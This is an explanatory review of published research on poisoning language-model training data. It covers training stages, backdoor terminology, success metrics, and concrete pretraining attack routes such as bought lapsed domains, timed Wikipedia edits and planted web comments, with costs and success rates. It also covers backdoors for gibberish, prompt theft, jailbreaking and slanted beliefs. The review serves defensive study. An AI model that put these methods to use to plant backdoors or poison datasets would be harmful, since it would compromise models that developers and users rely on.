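# Data poisoning attacks on language models and the defences against them: a comparison of published studies

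## What data poisoning is and where it can enter training

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes examples in a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Language models are an obvious target because their developers collect text from millions of people they know nothing about. Someone who can publish a web page or get a job rating chatbot answers may be able to influence a future model without breaking into anyone's computers.

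Researchers study data poisoning by attacking their own models to find out how much poisoned data an attacker would need and what the attack could achieve. They attack at different stages of training, and the stage matters mostly because it determines who supplies the data.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model's output moves closer to a target. The stages of training differ in where the target comes from.

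Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a model learning to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in text from web crawls, books and articles. Nobody has to label this text because it already contains the right answers. An attacker can exploit this by planting documents that supply the answers they want. If those documents always follow a brand name with praise, praise counts as the right answer after that name during training.

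Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality data mix. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its Olmo models, introduced a specialised mix late in pretraining (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) and later made this phase a separate stage called midtraining (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Because the late mix is smaller, a poisoned document makes up a larger share of it than it would of the whole crawl.

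A freshly pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers address this with instruction fine-tuning, in which they collect thousands to millions of example requests with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes raw web text as plentiful but low in quality, and these examples as scarce but high in quality.

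Preference data consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Developers use it because writing an ideal answer is slow, while most people can pick the better of two. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the usual method, in which the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The choices can come from paid raters, Reddit upvotes or another AI model. The reward model is an attractive target for attackers because, if it is trained on tampered pairs, it may also misjudge answers to prompts that never appeared in those pairs.

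The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the model writes its own training text at this stage, an outsider can't plant answers in it, but could corrupt the task, the answer key or the checking program.

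The order of the training stages isn't fixed. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes increasingly elaborate pipelines and proposes a common procedure that would let developers freely vary the mix and timing of the data. If developers adopt this procedure, it will become harder to tell which stage an attacker poisoned.

### Who supplies the data

European law now requires developers to disclose some information about their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they fill in a template that covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data, but the level of detail is limited to protect trade secrets.

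OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases of that model, reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text. Reading it all at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take one person over 50,000 years. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, partner companies and unnamed private third parties. Some text also comes from people who use ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings. Vendors and hired professionals write some of the text, and OpenAI's earlier models generate synthetic examples.

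Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has much the same list, and adds GitHub, which hosts code, and Hugging Face, where people share datasets and models. Anthropic trains on chats from users who allow it or who send in feedback. The company hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to do safety testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

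Both companies filter the data they collect, but neither summary mentions poisoning, so it's hard for outsiders to tell how well the filters would catch deliberately planted data. The summaries also group the data by source rather than by training stage, so this table's matching of sources to stages is partly inferred.

| Stage | One training item | Likely suppliers | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
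| Pretraining | A document | Website owners, publishers, dataset hosts, other models | Anyone able to publish or edit a page that a crawler visits |
| Instruction fine-tuning | A request and an answer | Vendors, hired professionals, users, public datasets, other models | A contractor, a user, whoever uploads a dataset |
| Preference data | Two answers and a choice | Crowd workers, users who press feedback buttons, AI judges | A dishonest rater or user |
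| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A task and its checker | Developers, vendors, public code repositories | Whoever writes the task, its answer key or its tests |

The right-hand column shows a trade-off between how easily an attacker can add data and how large a share of the dataset that data makes up. Anyone can publish a web page, but it will be one among billions. An attacker who gets hired as a contractor would work on a far smaller dataset. Synthetic data adds an indirect route, since a poisoned model that writes training examples for its successor might pass on the misbehaviour.

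Vassilev and colleagues list three cases in which users poisoned simpler systems. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also fed doctored samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware. The attackers relied on the fact that all three systems kept learning from new input after release. Users could also poison a model through stored chats that a company trains on months later, but this would be much slower.

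### The terms, in one toy example

Suppose a company trains a small classifier on 10,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. An attacker adds 100 scathing reviews that contain the made-up word "flumbrick" and are labelled positive. The trained classifier handles ordinary reviews as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels any review containing "flumbrick" positive, however negative the rest of it is.

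That is a backdoor, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the nonsense word "flumbrick". The classifier learns the trigger because training favours cues that predict the label. In this dataset, every review containing "flumbrick" is labelled positive, while a word like "dull" is only a fairly good sign of a bad review. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor because nobody at the company has a reason to type "flumbrick".

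A trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, or a situation the model is in. It can also be something that users type anyway, such as a politician's name. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which nobody needs to alter the input when the model is in use. This changes who gets hurt more than it changes the mechanism, because users who type a common name set off the backdoor themselves, whereas an attacker who relies on a nonsense word must find a way to get it in front of the model.

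Untriggered poisoning changes a model's behaviour without needing a trigger in the input. If the attacker relabels many negative reviews as positive, the classifier will lean positive on everything. The company will probably notice damage this broad. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard accuracy figures. A slight slant in a chatbot's opinions would be much harder to spot, because no accuracy figure measures it.

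An employee who skimmed the 100 planted reviews would see insults labelled "positive" and get suspicious. To avoid this, the attacker can put "flumbrick" only into reviews that really are positive. This is called clean-label poisoning, because a human checker would accept every label as correct. The model still learns to link the word with the label, but the link is weaker because those reviews contain many other signs of approval. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but consider them more realistic because attackers often don't control the labels.

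Definitions of "clean-label" vary a little between authors, and the difference matters for text. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, require only that the attacker alter the input and leave the original label in place. Fendley and colleagues require that a person would still agree with the label. A photograph with a few altered pixels meets both definitions. But inserting one "not" in a review can turn praise into scorn and make the unchanged label wrong, so the review meets only the first definition. The stricter definition is more useful because it describes what a checker could catch. Even when the label is correct, a careful reader would still notice an odd word such as "flumbrick" in the text.

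### Model poisoning and attacks on finished models

In all these variants the attacker tampers only with the data, and the company trains the model itself. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure or the weights. If the company had downloaded its review classifier from a stranger, the stranger could have trained it with a rigged objective or edited the weights by hand, and could have used poisoned data as well. Many businesses are exposed to this threat because they build on models that someone else trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in such models survived the customer's fine-tuning.

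A data poisoner, however, controls only a small part of the training set and none of the rest of the process, while a model poisoner controls everything until the model is delivered. A high success rate for model poisoning is therefore weak evidence of what someone with a few web pages could achieve. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as Fendley and colleagues observe, many studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack against it beforehand.

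Attacks on a finished model do not change its weights. A user may write a prompt that gets an assistant to ignore its restrictions (a jailbreak). An outsider may hide instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read, which is indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Some authors also use the word "poisoning" for planting documents in the database an assistant searches before it answers. This differs from data poisoning because deleting the document solves the problem if the assistant only looked it up, but not if the model has already trained on it. Prompt injection and poisoned search databases require different measurements and defences, and this comparison does not cover them.

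### From stop signs to free text

Poisoning is older than modern language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and spam filters were another early target. These attacks mostly aimed to make a model useless.

Backdoor attacks were first shown on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a network that recognises US traffic signs by adding copies of its training images with a small sticker pasted onto the stop sign, labelled as speed-limit signs. The sticker was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the unpoisoned network's 90%. The attack also worked with a Post-it note on a real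 stop sign near their office. They found groups of neurons in the poisoned networks that fired only when the sticker was present.

BadNets combines what are now called data poisoning and model poisoning. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training, so their attacker was the trainer and could change anything. Fendley and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as an example of poisoning through data alone. That fits the basic attack, but in a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings as well. They also retrained the poisoned network on Swedish signs to test whether the backdoor would survive. It survived in a weakened form, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on stickered ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract came only after they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by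 20, which is model poisoning.

Backdoors reached text classifiers around 2020. Triggers were harder to hide in text than in images, because a sentence can't change imperceptibly the way a pixel can. The earliest attacks that Fendley and colleagues review inserted short meaningless strings, like "flumbrick". Subtler triggers soon followed. One group in 2020 blended a concept into restaurant reviews, such as a mention of a waitress, and another in 2021 used the sentence's grammatical structure. Attacks also spread to machine translation and question answering, then to summarisers, which they caused to produce politically slanted output, and from 2023 to assistants that follow instructions.

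Success is harder to measure in these attacks on free text than in attacks on classifiers. A review classifier has two possible outputs, so researchers can measure a backdoor by counting how many triggered reviews come out positive. An assistant can produce any text. Fendley and colleagues describe the usual workaround, a "meta-task", in which researchers pick a function that scores the output for the property the attacker wanted, such as how insulting it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported success then depends on that function and, if the researchers want a yes or a no, on where they set the cutoff. It also matters how often an unpoisoned model does the same thing, since assistants sometimes criticise politicians without having been poisoned. If a poisoned assistant answers a question about a senator with four neutral sentences and one critical remark, a keyword search might miss the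 remark, an AI judge might count it, and two human readers could easily disagree.

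## How published studies can be put in one table

Researchers who disagree about which answers count as hits will report different success rates for the same attack, and studies also differ in many other ways. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for poisoned instruction fine-tuning, complain that earlier studies each chose their own tasks, models and evaluation method. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which many attacks were tested under common conditions, and their success varied substantially with the training procedure, model type and dataset. If one paper reports a 90% success rate and another 40%, the first attack may be better, or it may have had an easier test.

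A table can't remove these differences, but it can make them visible if it records the right facts about each study.

### Four choices and six measures

Fendley and colleagues offer the most useful starting point. They searched a database of academic papers for work published since 2018, kept 65 papers on attacks made during a language model's training, and recorded 34 traits of each. They group the traits into the attacker's choices, which they call specifications, and measures of how well the attack worked.

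There are four specifications:

- The *poison set* is the group of examples the attacker tampers with, such as all reviews that contain a certain name.
- The *trigger function* is the change the attacker makes to the input, often together with a change to the label.
- The *poison behaviour* is what the attacker wants the model to do.
- *Deployment* covers whether the attacker supplies only data or a finished model, and whether anyone has to insert the trigger once the model is in use.

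For the first three, Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete" choices from "meta" ones. A simple program can carry out a concrete choice, such as adding a fixed string to the end of a sentence. A meta choice depends on meaning or style. For example, the attacker might pick every text about politics, rewrite requests in biblical language, or aim for insulting output, whatever the wording. Defenders can filter for a fixed string much more easily than for a style.

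The six measures are attack success rate, clean performance, efficiency (how success depends on the amount of poison), persistence, whether the labels are clean, and stealthiness. Fendley and colleagues count seven in their formulas because they treat the stealthiness of the poisoned text and of the poisoned model separately.

Most papers treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no trait. Fendley and colleagues propose counting how many of the attacker's labels a human would agree with, which is sensible because an attack's labels could be mostly but not entirely correct. They call this count "human label disagreement", even though it rises with each label the human agrees with. The trait is worth recording because it can greatly change how much poison an attack needs. In one study they review, an attack with wrong labels reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the dataset, while the clean-label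 version needed 1.5%.

The scheme has one serious gap for comparing studies, because it records the amount of poison only as a percentage. Without the size of the dataset, we can't work out how many items the attacker had to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned items predicted success better than the percentage did. The omission had looked minor when the review came out in June 2025, four months before that paper.

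### Other ways to divide the field

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unusable, to make it produce wrong outputs, to extract private information and, for generative AI, to get around restrictions on what the system will produce. This suits a security team that wants to know what could go wrong, but it works less well for comparing studies, because one technique can serve several goals. The taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under both wrong outputs and privacy, so a single study could appear in two places. It also doesn't sort attacks by the amount of poison used.

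Sorting by capability can also misclassify attacks. In their chapter on predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data. But an attacker who uses an identity trigger, such as a politician's name, doesn't need to control the test data.

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks along seven dimensions, including what the attacker alters, how much the attacker knows, how widely the damage spreads, and whether the trigger stays fixed or adapts to each input. Most of their examples come from image classification, and the categories reflect this. A "single-class" attack makes a model worse at recognizing only one class of image. A chatbot that writes essays has no classes, so it's unclear where to put an attack that slants its answers about one politician.

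*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by whether the attacker acts before, during or after fine-tuning, and by four kinds of access. An attacker may be able to add training data, edit the weights, publish an adapter (a small file of extra weights that others can attach to a model), or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. This scheme separates data poisoning from model poisoning more clearly than most do. But Li and colleagues deliberately leave out pretraining, so their scheme can't be used to compare attacks across all stages of training.

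They also use the term "safety alignment drift" for any shift away from a model's original safety behaviour that needs no trigger. Their experiments show that entirely harmless fine-tuning data can cause such a shift, so a table organised around this category would mix attacks with accidental shifts.

Li and colleagues describe two benchmarks that classify attacks in yet other ways. BackdoorLLM sorts attacks into four types by mechanism, while ELBA-Bench sorts them only by whether they involve fine-tuning. ELBA-Bench therefore puts data poisoning and model poisoning during fine-tuning in the same group.

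*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks as three families of attack. The first two overlap, since someone who fine-tunes a model on a small harmful dataset has also chosen its training data.

### The formulas

Fendley and colleagues define attack success rate as an average over test inputs. In slightly simplified notation:

ASR = [F(y₁, M(T(x₁))) + … + F(yₙ, M(T(xₙ)))] / n

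n is the number of test inputs on which the attack is supposed to work, x₁ is the first of these inputs, and y₁ is its correct answer. T is the trigger function, which inserts the trigger into the input. If users type the trigger themselves, T leaves the input unchanged. M is the poisoned model, so M(T(x₁)) is its output for the first triggered input. F is the success function, which returns 1 if that output is what the attacker wanted, 0 if it isn't, and possibly a value in between for a partial success.

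Suppose a researcher tests the film-review classifier by inserting "flumbrick" into 200 negative reviews, and the classifier labels 180 of them positive. The attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%. If the researcher had used 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, even a perfect unpoisoned classifier would have shown a 50% success rate, because it would correctly label the positive reviews positive. Readers can therefore learn little from a success rate unless they know which inputs the researcher tested and how an unpoisoned model labels them.

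The poison share, which Fendley and colleagues call the poison rate, is simpler:

PR = |Dₚ| / |D|

The poisoned share is |Dₚ|/|D|, where D is the training set, Dₚ is its poisoned part, and the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". In the film-review example, the attacker adds 100 reviews to 10,000, so the share is 100/10,100, or just under 1%. Some studies of model poisoning report the share of training steps that the attacker corrupted, which isn't comparable with a share of the data.

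The success rate at one share of poisoned data is a single point on a curve. Fendley and colleagues reproduce a graph from an earlier study in which success rose steeply as the share increased from 1% to 5%, then levelled off between 5% and 40%. Testing only a 40% share would have made the attack seem to need far more poisoned data than it did.

The formula for persistence reuses the first one:

P(δ) = ASR(δ(M))

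δ (delta) stands for any change to the poisoned model M after the attack, such as further training or a defence, and δ(M) is the resulting model. If the company fine-tunes its classifier on clean reviews and it still labels 50 of the 200 test reviews positive, persistence is 25%.

Persistence is an attack's success rate after a defence is applied, not the fraction of its original success rate that survives. If a defence cuts one attack's success rate from 100% to 40% and another's from 42% to 40%, both have a persistence of 40%, even though the defence greatly weakened the first attack and barely affected the second. Comparing results therefore requires the success rates from both before and after the defence.

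Taken literally, the formula also covers only defences that act on a trained model. A developer who deletes suspicious documents before training has no poisoned model to repair. The natural equivalent is to train one model on all the data and another on the cleaned data, then compare their attack success rates.

### Counts, shares and tries

Even when two studies use the same formulas, their numbers may not be comparable. Three conversions show how large the distortions can be.

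The first conversion is from a count of poisoned documents to a share of the training data. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in pretraining corpora of different sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Their model with 600 million parameters trained on about 12 billion tokens, of which the poison made up 0.0035%. For their largest model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the figure was 0.00016%. The share fell by a factor of about 22, although the number of planted documents was the same. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the larger model was 22 times easier to poison.

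The second conversion turns a share of the corpus into a number of documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 100 million tokens. They give 50,000 poisoned documents as 0.01% of the corpus, or about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents.

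The 0.1% attack here therefore uses 2,000 times as many documents as the 250-document attack, and about 240 times as many tokens. The two attacks require very different attackers, since one person could write 250 web pages by hand. Language models make it cheap to write half a million, as Hu and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a real attacker would also have to publish them all online, have them crawled and get them past the developer's filters.

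Equal document counts can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues used documents of about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them would contain about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues planted in 250 documents.

The discrepancies are smaller for fine-tuning because the datasets are small, but they remain. Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, which is about 1% of the items. In a typical setup, the poisoned examples were longer than the clean ones and made up 1.8% of the tokens. They also made six passes over the data, so each model trained on every poisoned example six times, whereas Hu and colleagues made only one pass over their pretraining corpus.

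The third conversion concerns the number of tries. Hu and colleagues report a 92.7% success rate for their strongest attack on their largest model, but they ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the model produced the malicious command at least once. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That's reasonable for judging how dangerous such an agent is, but the result isn't comparable to the success rate of a classifier that gets one try per input.

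If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the chance that all 32 tries fail would be (1−p)³², so the chance of at least one success would be 1−(1−p)³². Setting this equal to 0.927 gives a p of about 8%.

The study's appendix gives the actual single-try rate as 50.9%, an average over three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The estimate of 8% is far too low because the prompts were not equally vulnerable. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. Instead, about 7% never did, while the others succeeded on 55% of their tries on average. In general, the formula gives only a lower bound on the single-try rate. The upper bound here is the 32-try rate itself, 92.7%, which would require the vulnerable prompts to succeed every time.

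No fixed factor converts a 32-try rate into a single-try rate either. With a different trigger, a model of the same size had a rate of 10.5% with 32 tries and 1.8% with one. Allowing 32 tries made the rate almost six times as high for this attack, compared with 1.8 times for the first. The only reliable single-try rate is therefore one that the researchers measured.

Papers also differ in whether they lead with an average or a best case. Sun and colleagues tested 16 versions of their attack on each of 12 models. The average success rate was 38.8%, and the best combination of attack and model reached 91.5%. A table that took the average from one paper and the maximum from another would not give a valid comparison.

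### What counts as success

The success function F can be almost anything, and at least five kinds are in use.

- **A changed label.** This is the usual test for classifiers. In a targeted attack only the attacker's chosen label counts, while in an untargeted one any wrong label will do. With ten possible labels, nine count as success in the untargeted case and one in the targeted case, so the untargeted attack is usually easier.
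- **A required piece of text.** Sun and colleagues search the output for a word, such as the name of a country, and Hu and colleagues for a command. This is cheap and repeatable, but the text could appear in a form that does no harm. Hu and colleagues had another model check a sample of the commands, and it judged that 98.5% would have run as written for one trigger and 93.7% for the other.
- **A rise in perplexity.** Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so it is high for gibberish. Souly and colleagues compare what the poisoned model writes with and without the trigger, and treat an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The result shows how garbled the output becomes, and can't be read as a percentage of prompts.
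- **A judge model's verdict.** When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, they had GPT-4o decide whether it had complied. Such a rate depends partly on the judge and on its instructions.
- **A shift in likelihood.** A researcher can take two fixed answers and compare how probable the model finds each of them before and after poisoning. This can detect a small bias, but the favoured answer may still be so improbable that the model would never write it.

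A paper may use several of these measures. Souly and colleagues use perplexity to measure gibberish, a judge to assess compliance with harmful requests, and, in a third experiment, a count of how often the model switches from English to German. Their conclusion that the number of poisoned items matters most is more convincing because it held under all three measures. Even so, a 90% rate of switching languages would not be equivalent to a 90% rate of complying with harmful requests.

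### What counts as stealthy

Papers use "stealthy" even less consistently. Fendley and colleagues found papers that use it to mean that the model performs normally on clean inputs, that the attacker poisoned only a small share of the data, or that the labels are correct. Fendley and colleagues reserve the term for two other properties, that the poisoned text looks natural to a reader or a filter and that the poisoned model carries no detectable traces. One such trace is a "spectral signature", a strong pattern that poisoned examples share in the model's internal activity.

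Other researchers have given "stealthy" other meanings. Zhao and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the poisoned examples are statistically similar to clean ones. Sun and colleagues use the word for attacks that don't affect tasks the attacker hasn't targeted. Their poisoned models mentioned the attacker's chosen word in only 0.47% of answers to such tasks. Souly and colleagues measure something closely related, "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger but isn't it. This matters to an attacker because a backdoor that reacts to similar phrases is more likely to activate by accident during testing.

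An attack can be stealthy by one measure but not by another. Some authors would call the "flumbrick" attack stealthy because it uses only about 1% of the data, but anyone who read the planted reviews would notice it. It therefore makes more sense to record these properties separately than to give each attack a single stealth score.

### The columns

The tables for attacks have seven columns and those for defences have five. Neither kind has a column for stealth. Instead, the poison share appears under the amount of poison, clean performance under the result, and resistance to detection under the defences tested.

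| Column | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Study and date (all tables) | Models and training methods change quickly, so an old result may not hold for current models. |
| What the attacker controls | This separates people who can publish a web page from people who can edit a private dataset or train the model themselves. |
| Amount of poison (count and share) | The count shows how much the attacker must plant, and the share shows how diluted it is. Neither follows from the other without the size of the dataset. |
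| Task | Some behaviours and triggers are much easier to plant than others. Changing only the trigger moved the 32-try result of Hu and colleagues from 92.7% to 10.5%. |
| Model and size | Results don't always carry over. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor which reportedly spread between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. |
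| Result | A percentage needs its definition of success, and the number of tries if there was more than one. |
| Defences tested | An attack that works on an undefended model may fail against a simple filter. |
| What the defender needs | Some defences require trusted clean data or access to the weights, which a company that rents a model may not have. |
| Attacks tested | Li and colleagues found that defences for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. |
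| Attack success before and after | The figure after a defence means little without the figure before it. |
| Cost | A defence can use a lot of computing time, throw away good data or make the model worse. A never-poisoned twin, trained identically on clean data, shows how much of the damage comes from the defence and how much from the poison. |

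## Poisoning the pretraining corpus

In most experiments on pretraining poisoning, the researchers control the training set and add the poisoned documents themselves. They don't test whether an attacker could get those documents into the corpus, which would probably be the hardest step in a real attack.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get chosen content into a dataset without guessing which pages a crawler will visit. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute billions of pictures. Each user downloads the pictures afresh. When the owner of a listed site stops paying for its domain, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures.

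At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. Newer datasets were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image recognition model on it. The attack changed the model's label for the targeted image 60% of the time.

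Language models are less exposed to this trick. Common Crawl stores copies of the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain can't alter existing copies and has to wait for a later crawl. Dataset maintainers can also publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every file, so that users can discard anything that has changed. Six of the affected datasets now do this. However, this also discards files that changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals.

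The other attack, which matters more for text, exploits the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia makes the fixed copies that developers train on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the copying stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverts it right afterwards. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated conservatively from 18 months of edit history that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the English copy. In 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

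In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) took the 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. They multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for the first Olmo models and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole corpus. To do that, the attacker would have to replace the entire text of every Wikipedia article within about a day. Carlini and colleagues themselves expected rate limits and bans to prevent anything on that scale.

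The 6.5% figure is more useful as a success rate per edit. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in the copy of Wikipedia would need about 250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits. Someone would probably notice that many, but making them is much more plausible than rewriting Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues also proposed remedies. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them. Holding each copy for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

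### Comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain the Olmo 3 models. They instead studied comment sections, which exist all over the web and let people add text to pages they don't own.

They split the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus into three factors:

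P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in the stored pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the software that strips a web page down to plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied the Dolma 3 filters. Simple rules about things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that makes 5.5%. The whole chain is therefore:

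0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would need roughly 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

An attempt here means picking a random page, and most random pages have no comment section, which an attacker can see before posting anything. Among pages with comment sections, the success rate is 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4%, so 250 successes would take only about 6,300 posted comments. But the 3.4% of pages with comment sections includes some where commenters must first create an account. Graf and colleagues broke the pages down by platform and found that about 23% of those with comment sections accepted comments without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to look through about 820,000 random pages to place the 6,300 comments.

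The real success rate is probably lower than Graf and colleagues estimated. For good ethical reasons, they didn't post on live websites, so their estimate leaves out moderators and most spam protection. It also assumes that a crawler visits the page while the comment is still there. They tested only one developer's filters.

Those filters judge whole pages, so a short comment makes little difference to the score. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had got through, but survival didn't significantly improve.

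The figure of 250, however, comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. At 37.5 words each, 250 comments contain only about 9,400 words. Graf and colleagues show that a few hundred comments could get into a corpus, but nobody has shown that so little text would plant a backdoor.

Advertisements might be an even easier route if their text reached the corpus, since anyone can pay to display text on thousands of sites. But Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a script fetches the advertisement when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. When they revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run them, 76% of the slots held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents browsers keep apart from the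 surrounding page. Another 5.6% put text directly into the page, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than text written by advertisers.

Some developers also use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by rewriting poisoned pages with GPT-4o-mini. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, and random gibberish in 1.2%. Existing research on the effects of poisoning may therefore apply less to models trained on rephrased text, because researchers have studied gibberish most thoroughly.

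### Four goals at a share of 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch to find out whether pretraining poison would still work after the developer had turned the model into an assistant. They used five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained each on 100 billion tokens. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts and used the formats of five other models, because an outsider wouldn't know which format the developer would use. After pretraining, the models went through instruction fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data.

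They trained separate models for four goals:

- **Gibberish.** When a trigger appears, the model produces nonsense. This worked for up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the models wrote as normally as unpoisoned ones.
- **Prompt theft.** The trigger makes the model repeat the text it has been given, which may include a company's private instructions. Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did in response to a handwritten request designed to extract the same text.
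- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger should make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often, on any consistent basis, than clean ones.
- **Slanted beliefs.** The model favours one product over another, or gets a factual comparison wrong, for every user and without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured the shift in likelihood between two fixed answers, and found a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice.

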